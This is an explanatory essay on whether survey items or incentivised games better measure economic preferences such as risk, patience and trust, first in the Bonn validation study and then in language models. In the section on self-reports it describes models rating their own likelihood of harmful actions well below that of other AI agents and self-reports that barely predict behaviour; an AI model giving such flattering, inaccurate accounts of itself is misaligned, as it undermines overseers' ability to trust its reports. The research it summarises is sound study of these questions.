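# Survey items or incentivised games: measuring the economic preferences of language models

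## How survey items were validated against paid games in people

An economic preference is a stable tendency in how someone trades off outcomes, such as a sure gain against a larger uncertain one, money today against more money next year, or their own income against a stranger's. Economists measure preferences because they use them, together with beliefs, to explain and predict choices. The established method is the incentivised game, a choice experiment with a cash payout, in which a careless or insincere choice costs the player money. Such games are slow and expensive. A survey item, such as a request to rate one's own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, takes a few seconds, but respondents lose no money by answering carelessly or insincerely.

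Researchers have started to use both survey items and paid games on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now let these models negotiate, shop and plan on their behalf, so it would be useful to know how a model trades off outcomes when nobody has told it how to. Survey items are appealing for this purpose, as they are for studying people. Economists trust them largely because of one study of German students, in which the economist Armin Falk of the University of Bonn and his colleagues identified which answers predict play in paid games. Whether the items are useful for studying a model depends a good deal on what that study established about people, and how.

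*The Preference Survey Module*, a discussion paper by Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), describes the design most fully. Their journal version (2023) appeared under the same title in *Management Science*. The module is a set of twelve survey items, two for each of six preferences.

### Six preferences and a game for each

Risk taking is the willingness to accept an uncertain outcome in place of a sure one. Falk and colleagues measured it with a price list, a table of 21 rows in which students chose between a fixed lottery and a safe payment that rose from row to row. The lottery paid 1,000 points or nothing, with equal chances, and the safe payment rose from 0 to 1,000 points in steps of 50. A hundred points were worth 80 cents. Someone with consistent tastes takes the lottery at first and later switches to the safe payment. The switching point brackets their certainty equivalent, the sure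 amount that is worth as much to them as the lottery. The lottery yields 500 points on average, so a student who prefers a safe 300 gives up 200 points of expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

At the end, the computer picked one row at random and paid it out. Since any row could be picked, students could not gain by misstating a choice and might end up with the option they liked less. Each student filled in two such lists with slightly different amounts, and the measure was the average of the rows at which they switched. Even with real money at stake, 86 of the 409 students chose inconsistently, going back and forth between the lottery and the safe payment in at least one list.

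Patience, which economists study as time discounting, is the willingness to wait for a larger reward. The game was again a price list. Students chose between 400 points today and a larger sum in 12 months, and the implied annual return on waiting rose from 0 to 60 percent over 25 rows. Switching to the delayed payment in a later row indicates less patience. Both payments came by post, in an envelope that the students addressed themselves, so that doubts about the payment or the inconvenience of collecting it would affect both options equally.

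One game, the investment game, measured both trust and positive reciprocity. Two strangers start with 500 points each. The first mover may send any part of this to the second mover, and the experimenter doubles or triples the amount sent. The second mover can then return any amount, including nothing. Suppose the first mover sends 200 points, which the experimenter triples to 600, and the second mover returns 300. The first mover ends with 600 points and the second with 800. Both have more than they started with, but only because the first mover risked getting nothing back. The amount sent measures trust, the willingness to rely on a stranger's good conduct, and the amount returned measures positive reciprocity, the willingness to give something up to repay kindness. Second movers stated in advance how much they would return for each amount they might receive, so the measure did not depend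 on how generous their partner was.

To measure altruism, meaning giving with no expectation of return, researchers gave each student 300 points and let them decide how many to donate to a charity. Students could pick a charity from a list that included the German Red Cross and Greenpeace, or name their own. They could later check on a website that the money had arrived.

Negative reciprocity is the willingness to punish unfairness at a cost to oneself. Falk and colleagues measured it with two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 500 points, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. The lowest offer a responder will accept shows how much he or she would give up to deny an unfair proposer the gain. The second game was a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each chose whether to join a project. They earned 480 points each if both joined and 300 each if both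 stayed out. If only one joined, that player earned 240 and the other earned 540. Players could also pay to have points deducted from their partner, and the measure was how much they would spend to punish a partner who stayed out when they had joined. The team put the two measures on a common scale and averaged them.

In each game with a partner, students played once with a new stranger, so they had no motive to build a reputation. They learned the results only at the end of the session.

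### From 199 candidate items to twelve

The 409 participants were Bonn students who had never taken part in an economic experiment. Each came to the laboratory twice, a week apart, for about two hours, and earned 64 euros on average. In one session, students played the games on risk and patience and answered the survey questions on the four social preferences. In the other, they played the games on social preferences and answered the survey questions on risk and patience. About half of the students had the sessions in the opposite order. Each student therefore played the game for a preference a week before or after answering the survey questions about it. The tasks were separated because people like to appear consistent, to themselves as well as to others. A student who has just described herself as generous may donate more than she otherwise would, and the survey would then seem to predict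 a donation it had partly caused.

The survey contained 199 items, roughly 30 for each preference. For each preference, students first rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, then answered questions about how others see them, how they compare with other people, and particular areas of life such as money. They also made hypothetical versions of the choices in the games. Before selecting items, Falk and colleagues removed those that would make no sense to large parts of the population, such as items on horse betting, drugs, hitchhikers or the respondent's job.

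The team used regressions to select the items. For each preference, they predicted the score in the paid game from every possible combination of the matching survey items and noted the best combination of each size. Adding items always improves the fit to the data at hand, partly because the regression also fits chance variation. Researchers usually correct for this with an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each item to a measure of the regression's misfit. The Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 per item. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is about 6 for some 400 people, so it favours shorter lists. Under the BIC, two items were best for trust, altruism and negative reciprocity, and three for the rest. Under the AIC, two items were best only for positive reciprocity.

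To settle how many items to use, the team tested predictions on 80 students from a pre-test, whose data had not been used to select the items. The pre-test covered risk, patience, trust and positive reciprocity, and for each of these the two-item version predicted the students' choices in the games with the smallest squared error. The pre-test had no data on altruism or negative reciprocity, so the team split the main sample into parts, estimated the weights on all parts but one and predicted the choices in the remaining part. Two items again gave the smallest errors. The team's earlier choice of the BIC had favoured shorter versions, but the prediction tests also supported using two items.

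These are the twelve items, in paraphrase:

- **Risk taking.** A list of 31 hypothetical choices between an even chance of 300 euros and a safe amount from 0 to 300 euros; and a self-rating, from 0 to 10, of one's general willingness to take risks.
- **Patience.** A list of 25 hypothetical choices between 100 euros today and 100 to 185 euros in 12 months; and a self-rating, in comparison with others, of one's willingness to give up something today for a later benefit.
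- **Trust.** The amount one would send as first mover in a hypothetical investment game with 20 euros each; and how well it describes one to assume the best intentions in people until convinced otherwise.
- **Altruism.** The amount one would give to charity after winning 1,000 euros in a lottery; and a self-rating of one's willingness to share, without expecting anything in return, when it comes to charity.
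- **Positive reciprocity.** The amounts one would return as second mower in the hypothetical investment game after receiving 5, 10, 15 or 20 euros; and the choice of a bottle of wine, priced from 5 to 30 euros, as thanks to a stranger whose 20-minute lift cost him about 20 euros.
- **Negative reciprocity.** Whether one would accept 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 euros out of 100 in a hypothetical ultimatum game; and a self-rating of one's willingness to punish unfair behaviour even at a cost.

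Most pairs have a quantitative item, usually the game itself without the payment, and a qualitative item in which respondents rate their own disposition. Positive reciprocity is the exception, because the choice of wine is also a hypothetical decision with amounts. This distinction matters throughout the debate about language models, because respondents to a hypothetical game at least make a choice of some sort, rather than only describing themselves.

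### From two answers to a score

Falk and colleagues combined the two answers into one number. They first standardised each answer by subtracting the sample's average and dividing by the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, so a standardised answer of +1 is one standard deviation above the average student. They then combined the standardised answers using weights from the regression. The table lists these weights and each item's correlation with the paid game. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

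| Preference | Game-like item: correlation | Weight | Other item: correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Patience | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| Trust | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Altruism | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The minus signs for patience arise because the game counts impatience, while the self-rating counts the willingness to wait.

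For example, a student might score +1 on the hypothetical risk list and −0.5 on the risk self-rating, both in standard deviations from the average. With the unrounded weights, the student's combined score is 0.2758 × 1 + 0.2034 × (−0.5), or about 0.17. The student is therefore predicted to take about 0.17 standard deviations more risk in the paid game than the average participant. *Revalidating a survey instrument for measuring risk preferences* (Bittner, Haering and colleagues, 2024) reports an average self-rating of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.1 for the Bonn sample, so the −0.5 corresponds to a raw answer of about 3. A raw answer means little without a comparison group, and the weights were estimated for differences between Bonn students. Interpreting a language model's answer of 3 in the same way requires first deciding whether to compare it with these students, other people or other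 models.

For five of the six preferences, the game-like item has a larger weight than the other item, nearly five times as large for trust. For altruism, the other item has the larger weight, although both correlate almost equally with the paid donation. This may be because the game-like item involves a hypothetical windfall of 1,000 euros, while students actually had 2.40 euros in hand, but the study does not test this.

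Together, the two items correlate with the paid game at 0.41 for risk taking, 0.59 for patience, 0.67 for trust, 0.42 for altruism, 0.58 for positive reciprocity and 0.37 for negative reciprocity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other explains, so the risk items explain about 17 percent of the differences between people in risky play, and the trust items explain about 46 percent of the differences in trust play.

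These correlations are somewhat inflated because they come from the same students used to choose the items and estimate the weights. The 30 candidate items form 435 possible pairs, and the best pair's fit will be partly due to chance. In the pre-test sample of 80, the correlation between predicted and actual play was 0.59 for patience, as high as in the sample used to choose the items, and 0.44 for positive reciprocity. It dropped to 0.29 for risk and from 0.67 to 0.26 for trust. The pre-test estimates are imprecise because the sample was small, and the pre-test allowed students who had taken part in experiments before. Still, trust appears to be the best predicted of the six preferences in the selection sample and the worst predicted of the four in the pre-test, so anyone who cites the 0.67 should also cite the 0.26.

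### The Global Preference Survey

The module was too long for interviews by telephone or on the doorstep, so the team also made a streamlined version, which became the Global Preference Survey. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) reports that the survey had to fit into seven or eight minutes and reached some 80,000 people in 76 countries as part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll, an annual international survey.

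It also has twelve items, but the set is different. For risk and patience, a staircase of five choices replaces the long list, and each answer determines the next offer. For risk, the safe payment falls after a respondent takes it and rises after they choose the lottery. The five choices distinguish 32 positions, about as many as the full 31-row list. The survey drops the hypothetical investment and ultimatum games. It now measures trust with only the statement about people's intentions, and negative reciprocity with three self-descriptions, one of them about taking revenge.

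This reduced the items' explanatory power much more for some preferences than for others. Falk and colleagues report that the share of differences in paid-game behaviour explained by the items fell by only 2 percentage points for risk and 4 for patience. For negative reciprocity, it fell by about 10 points from about 14, leaving very little. Researchers who use "the validated items" with a language model should therefore say which of the two sets they mean, since the evidence for them differs.

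Interviews in 22 countries also led to wording changes. Some Muslim respondents refused to answer a question about a lottery because gambling is forbidden to them, so "lottery" became "random draw". "Charity" caused confusion in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and became "good cause". Where inflation was high, people said they would take any money at once, so respondents are now told to assume stable prices. Wording that measured a preference in Bonn had measured something else elsewhere, such as a religious rule or an expectation about prices. These items lacked measurement invariance, the property that an item relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations.

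### How good could the correlation be?

The correlation of 0.41 between the risk items and the risk game can't be judged against 1, because the game is itself a noisy measure. People misread a row, get bored or change their minds, so a student who plays twice, a week apart, may not switch at exactly the same point.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result on repetition. More exactly, it is the share of the differences in a measured score that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Noise widens the spread of both scores without adding anything to what they have in common, and so it pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and if the noise in the two measures is independent, the effect has a simple form:

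observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

If people's preferences don't change between two plays of the same game, the true correlation between the plays is 1 and their reliabilities are equal, so the observed correlation is the game's reliability. Falk and colleagues had 44 subjects play the games twice, a week apart, and used the correlation between the two plays as a benchmark for how well the survey items correlated with the games.

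The 2016 discussion paper is unclear about whether its benchmark figures are correlations or R², the share of differences explained, which is the square of a correlation. The team call them correlations in one sentence but describe computing R² in the sentences around it. The table shows the figures as printed and their square roots.

| Preference | Two survey items with game | Repeat figure as printed | Its square root |
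|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Patience | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Altruism | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The printed retest figures are probably squared correlations. If they were plain correlations, survey answers would predict play better than earlier play in the same game does for four of the six preferences. The formula allows this, since a survey item may be less noisy than the game, but it would be a remarkable result, and the team does not claim it. The survey column certainly holds plain correlations. *The Preference Survey Module* (Kosfeld and Sharafi 2023), a replication with students in Tehran, reprints explained shares of 0.452 for trust and 0.175 for altruism from the original regressions, which are about the squares of the column's 0.67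 and 0.42. The second column should therefore be compared with the last. On that reading, the survey items' correlation with play is 88 percent of the retest correlation for positive reciprocity, about 70 percent for risk and patience, and 56 percent for negative reciprocity. These results are respectable, but they fall some way short of the near-equality that the printed figures suggest.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions about the underlying preference. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk items have a reliability of 0.7. If the game's reliability is 0.59, the true correlation would be 0.41 / √(0.7 × 0.59), or 0.64. If it is 0.35, the true correlation would be 0.83. A correlation of 0.83 would mean that the survey and the game measure almost the same thing, while 0.64 would mean that they overlap substantially but not completely. The benchmark is also imprecise, because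 with 44 people a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with anything from about 0.35 to 0.75.

### What the study does and does not validate

"Validated" can mean several things, and the Bonn study supports some of them better than others. Convergent validity is agreement between two different measures of the same preference, and the correlations above are evidence of it. Criterion validity is a measure's ability to predict the behaviour it is meant to stand for. If that behaviour is play in the paid game, the same correlations are evidence of criterion validity too. If it is behaviour in ordinary life, the Global Preference Survey provides further evidence. Falk and colleagues found that patient people are more likely to save, that people who report taking risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, and that such links look broadly similar in almost all of the countries.

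A measure has discriminant validity if it agrees more with other measures of the same preference than with measures of different preferences. The selection procedure did not test for this. The team judged each item by how well it predicted the game for its own preference, so an item on risk that predicted donations just as well would have passed. A sample of students at one German university also cannot establish measurement invariance. Later replications in other countries gave mixed results. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Surveys and Behavioral Experiments*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2025) found that the hypothetical games held up better than the self-ratings in China, Iran and Kenya. Language models differ from the original German sample more than any of these populations do.

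### Some facts about language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and computes a score for every possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word or a numeral, and the scores are called logits. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

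Suppose a model is answering the risk self-rating, only "6" and "7" have any real chance, and the logit of "7" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model will answer 7 in 73 percent of cases and 6 in the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of sevens rises to 88 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always 7. The model itself is the same throughout, but a researcher who repeats the question would see varied answers at a temperature of 1 and identical answers near zero. Reliability in the Bonn study concerns differences between respondents, so this kind of agreement doesn't measure it. Where the developer gives access to the logits, researchers can get the whole distribution from them without repeating the question. This works less well with the many current models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, because the logits at the final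 answer depend on that reasoning, which differs from run to run.

A prompt is the text that a model receives. It includes the question, any instructions from the user or developer, and everything earlier in the same conversation (a session). Earlier answers in a session can therefore influence later ones, much as a student's self-description might influence her donation half an hour later. A new session has no record of those answers, provided that any memory function of the product is off. Researchers can therefore separate a model's answers immediately and at no cost by starting a new session, whereas Falk and colleagues needed a week to separate their measurements.

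A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people, that includes surveys, economics textbooks and accounts of the investment game. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of texts, such as exemplary answers to typical requests or answers that raters preferred over others. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it also shapes how the assistant describes itself. A chatbot's statement that it is cautious, or that as a program it has no use for money, may therefore come from examples chosen for that purpose, regardless of how the chatbot chooses between a lottery and a safe payment.

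## The case for survey items, and what an incentive means for a model

Economists distrust hypothetical choices because the person choosing has nothing to lose. A paid game removes that worry for people, but it is hard to see what it would remove for a language model. To have a model play the ultimatum game, a researcher writes the rules into a prompt and reads a number from the reply. The model receives nothing, whether the prompt mentions points, euros or "hypothetical" euros. The game is therefore already a hypothetical choice, with almost the same wording as the quantitative items of the Preference Survey Module.

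A model samples its answer a to a prompt x from a probability distribution p(a | x, θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose one researcher runs a donation game and then sends the chosen amount to the Red Cross, while another uses the same prompt and sends nothing. Because x and θ are the same in both cases, the answers come from the same distribution, and a payment made afterwards can't affect them.

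Strictly speaking, this holds for people too. The students in Bonn also chose first and were paid later, so they were motivated by the expectation of payment. But being in a university laboratory gave them good reason to expect the money, whereas a model has only the wording of the prompt. On this view, a researcher who tests whether a model's hypothetical choices predict its play in the "real" game is comparing two nearly identical prompts, and might as well use the survey item.

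This is a strong argument for the hypothetical games in the module, but the self-ratings need a separate defence. The hypothetical games are also close but not exact copies of the paid ones. The paid lottery in Bonn was worth 8 euros, while the one in the survey item is worth 300. Economists would expect a student to treat the two much alike, but we would need to check whether a model does.

### What payment does for people

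Experimental economists justify payment with induced value theory, which Vernon Smith developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. In this theory, an experimenter can control what participants care about if they always want more of the reward, the reward depends on their choices, and it outweighs their other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please. In a market experiment, payment gives value to an otherwise worthless token. An experimenter studying preferences wants to learn participants' existing tastes, and pays them so that they lose something by misstating those tastes.

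The effect of real money on people's choices is less settled than the practice of paying them suggests. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the money is real. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) call the human evidence on this gap inconclusive in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a study of how to run economic experiments on models. Raising the stakes in games that already pay has modest effects, according to the summary in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). People give away a slightly smaller share, reject fewer low offers when the stakes are very high, and become more averse to risk. Higher incentives reduce the spread of behaviour more often than they shift the average, presumably because people are more attentive.

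Wang and colleagues think that models need incentives less than people do, because a model may have no utility function of its own that would give it a reason to lie. As a substitute, they suggest telling the model to maximise its hypothetical payoff. That instruction is a mistake when the aim is to measure a default preference. In a dictator game, where one player divides money between itself and another, a model that follows the instruction will keep the whole sum, and the researcher will learn only that it follows instructions.

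An answer can also be skewed without being a lie. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do various harmful things, and how often capable AI agents in general would. The rates models gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. Training a model to describe itself agreeably could skew its answers much as vanity skews people's, and with a model no payment counteracts this.

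### Three contrasts that paid games bundle together

A paid game differs from a self-rating in three ways. It pays the player, it asks for a choice rather than a description, and the choice has consequences for the player and often for someone else, whereas a questionnaire only describes situations. In research on people these differences usually occur together, so there is little need to distinguish them, but with a model one can occur without the others.

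For a language model, the only difference between a paid and an unpaid task is whether the prompt mentions payment. Researchers have begun to test whether this changes the answers.

The distinction between choosing and self-rating still fully applies when a model isn't paid. A request to split 100 euros and a request to rate one's own generosity are different texts, and the lack of payment does not imply that a model will answer them consistently. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) shifted how four models rated their own risk taking without reliably shifting the risks the models took.

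Described choices and choices with consequences also differ for models, though for another reason than in people. Researchers can't rely on a loss hurting a model. But when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a browser or a payment system, the result of one step becomes part of the input to the next. If it sells at a loss today, its input tomorrow includes a lower balance. Consequences then matter as information, whether or not the model cares about them. A one-shot game has no next step, so its consequences can't affect the model's choices in this way.

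None of this requires a model to want anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses "preference" descriptively and takes no position on whether models have experiences. The descriptive sense is enough for the question here.

### Telling a model about money

The simplest substitute for paying a model is to promise it payment in the prompt. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a promise changes performance. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under each of several prompts. In one, the researchers told the models that there was no pay, and in another they promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. The models got 68.1 percent right without the promise and 68.6 percent with it.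 When the prompt also cast the model as a human participant, the figure was 68.6 percent with or without the promise.

The promise of a reward made no measurable difference to the models' accuracy on sums. Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that models have no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation. That seems too strong for models that reason at length before answering, because they can vary how much they write. The experiment doesn't show whether a promise changes a preference, because it used sums, which have a right answer, unlike a choice about how to divide a pie.

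Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring preferences. They had four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and small versions of Llama and Qwen) make 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two risky accounts or between themselves and a stranger. From these choices they computed an index of consistency, which is 1 if some stable set of preferences could explain all 25 choices. Removing the hypothetical payment rule from the prompt had no substantial effect on the index. But a model that always keeps half and one that always keeps everything can both score 1, so the payment rule might have changed what the models preferred without affecting the index.

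The fullest evidence on stated money comes from *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). It reuses a design that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in north-east India, where researchers could afford very large stakes. The villagers played the ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the same instructions and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model played as proposer in the ultimatum game and as dictator in the other, with either no prior wealth or 493 rupees. With 150 queries for each combination of stake, game and wealth, every model gave about 3,000 answers.

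The table shows the average offer in the ultimatum game, as a percentage of the stake, for the villagers and seven of the models.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
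| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The villagers' offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, although only 24 proposers played for the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell steadily, though they were far lower than the villagers'. Kimi K1.5 offered an average of 1 rupee out of 200, then 380 out of 2,000, then 100 out of 20,000. No plausible taste for fairness would produce that pattern, but a reaction to particular numerals might.

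Polachek and colleagues also fitted a regression of the offered share on the logarithm of the stake. The coefficient for the villagers was −0.020, so a tenfold stake lowered their offers by about 4.6 percentage points (0.020 × ln 10). The models' coefficients ranged from −0.010 to +0.003. For Opus 4.1, even a ten-thousandfold increase in the stake would lower offers by only about 9 points. Small changes in wording often affected the models' offers more than the stake did. The prompts opened with an instruction to respond as if human, and repeating it at the end of the ultimatum prompt raised the offers of Opus 4.1 by about 21 percentage points and those of Kimi K1.5 by 30.

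A proposer who fears rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Only five of the ten models offered more.

Several features of the design limit what the study can show about incentives. Polachek and colleagues promised cash in every prompt, so they could compare large promises with small ones, but not with no promise at all. They asked for human-like answers throughout, so the answers mix a model's default preference with its prediction of how people would answer. They also told proposers that the smallest offer would earn them the most money, as Andersen and colleagues had told the villagers. It is also unclear which models they tested, because the appendix lists the identifier of Claude Opus 4.5 for the model that the text calls Opus 4.1, and the identifier of GPT-5 for the model it calls GPT-5.1.

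Other experiments also suggest that models respond to the size of payoffs differently from people. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports that multiplying all payoffs by a constant shifted cooperation by up to 0.636, in Grok, even though the payoffs had no consequence for anyone. Five models moved in different, often opposite directions. Much of the change came at or below the original payoffs, where people would hardly notice a difference, so the models are probably not just reproducing a human response to stakes learned from text. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) varied the amounts and units in dictator games and found that DeepSeek and Claude stayed mostly stable while other models were much more erratic.

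Stated money doesn't affect models the way real money affects people, so describing a prompt as a paid game doesn't in itself make it a better measure than a survey item. But changing the stated amount from 200 to 2,000 rupees moved Opus 4.1's offer by nearly 30 points, so a survey item with 300 euros can't replace a game with 8 euros just because their wording is similar.

### Letting the money be real

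Mentioning real payment also raises ethical and practical problems. Wang and colleagues list avoiding deception among the basic rules of experimental economics. The rule protects the method as well as the participants, because people who learn that experimenters lie about money stop believing them. Belotti and colleagues promised the models a bonus that the models could not receive. A model doesn't remember such a promise from one session to the next, but later models may be trained on the published paper. A researcher who does pay would then have trouble making the offer credible.

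A donation is the easiest payment to honour. The money in the Bonn altruism game already went to a charity, so a researcher could run the game on a model without changing its structure, then make the prompt true by donating the amount the model chose. But a model can't distinguish a true promise from a false one in the same words, so keeping the promise might not affect its answer. The researcher would have to add something the model can check, such as a payment tool that returns a receipt.

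An agent with a budget has something like an incentive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let a modified Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked the model into selling them products, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost. The losses were real, though they fell on Anthropic. They would have been hard to predict from the model's answers to a hypothetical price list, because they arose from repeated persuasion by customers, which a price list doesn't include.

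In another experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100 in gift cards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and exchanged the goods in only one of them, so the experiment resembles a comparison of real and hypothetical stakes. But it falls short as a measurement of the model's own preferences, because an employee told each agent what to buy, what to sell and how to bargain.

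A real budget gives a model's choices the consequences that a one-shot prompt lacks, but it also introduces a principal, the person whose money it is. A model that spends carefully may be cautious by default, or it may be acting on a perceived duty to that person. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give the model a budget with no stated purpose, which would be unusual.

### Reward in training

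One kind of reward does change what a model does. In reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights (θ in the formula above) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because this also changes the preference being measured, a training reward is not equivalent to payment in an experiment, which is supposed to reveal a person's preferences without changing them.

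Other forms of fine-tuning do the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance. The model's later portfolio choices closely matched those targets. After such training, a researcher can no longer measure how the model trades off risk by default. But the technique is useful for testing survey items, because it produces models whose preferences the researcher has set and therefore knows.

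### Can a model report what it was trained to do?

The main argument for self-ratings comes from fine-tuned models. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious decisions. The examples did not describe the tendency behind them. When the researchers asked a model trained on risky decisions how it would describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking" (quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

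Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They trained it to prefer a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. In one test question, they asked the model to rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100, which is almost the same as the module's risk item. All of the model's answers counted as correct descriptions of its training. The team could also produce the same self-description without fine-tuning by steering, which means adding one fixed direction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Directions learned from a different task, writing insecure code, led to correct answers about risk only about a tenth of the time, so the effect is specific to the trained behaviour.

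A perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to name the right end of the scale. In one question, the researchers even mentioned that they had fine-tuned the model to choose between lotteries in a particular way. A useful survey item has to rank models that differ by degrees, which is harder.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a test with degrees. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice, such as between two flats. Every option had five attributes, for example ceiling height and floor area, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the larger weighted sum:

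value of option o = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here oᵢ is the normalised value of attribute i and ωᵢ is the character's weight for it. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training examples. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used those to estimate the weights it was applying. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked.

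In fresh sessions, Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense about flats can't explain the difference, since a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters that the examples hadn't covered. It also improved the models' reports on preferences that nobody had trained into them.

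A correlation of around 0.5 is within the range of the Bonn items, which correlate with the paid games at 0.37 to 0.67. But the Bonn correlations compare people with one another, while Plunkett and colleagues compared weights within a single model, where each set of weights belonged to a character the model was playing.

Researchers disagree about whether a model inspects itself when it describes its own risk preferences. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the result on risky choices to require privileged access, meaning that the model draws on information about its own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, since training a model to take risks may simply have taught it to call itself a risk taker as well, without any self-inspection. The success of a single steering direction fits that explanation, because one intervention could change both the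 model's choices and its self-descriptions. For a survey item, it doesn't matter which explanation is right, as long as the self-descriptions and choices continue to change together.

That condition may not hold for commercial chatbots. In these experiments, one short round of fine-tuning on choices shaped both the choices and the self-description, whereas a commercial chatbot may have learned its self-description from separate examples. Blandfort and Pawar tested models as their developers had released them and found that self-reports barely predicted behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04. The experiments with fine-tuned models show that a self-rating *can* carry information about a disposition, and give a rough idea of how much in favourable conditions.

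Developers could try to create those conditions on purpose. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers give each of many copies of a model a known behaviour, then train a single set of add-on weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. Ideally, the add-on would also work on a model whose behaviour nobody knows. This amounts to training the survey respondent to answer accurately, an option Falk and colleagues never had. The risk is that the training may also change the behaviour being reported. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, the behaviour changed too, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

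### What an item saves

The case for using survey items with people is largely that they cost less than incentivised games. The students in Bonn earned about 26,000 euros in all, and a few survey questions could have saved much of that money. The cost comparison is different for models.

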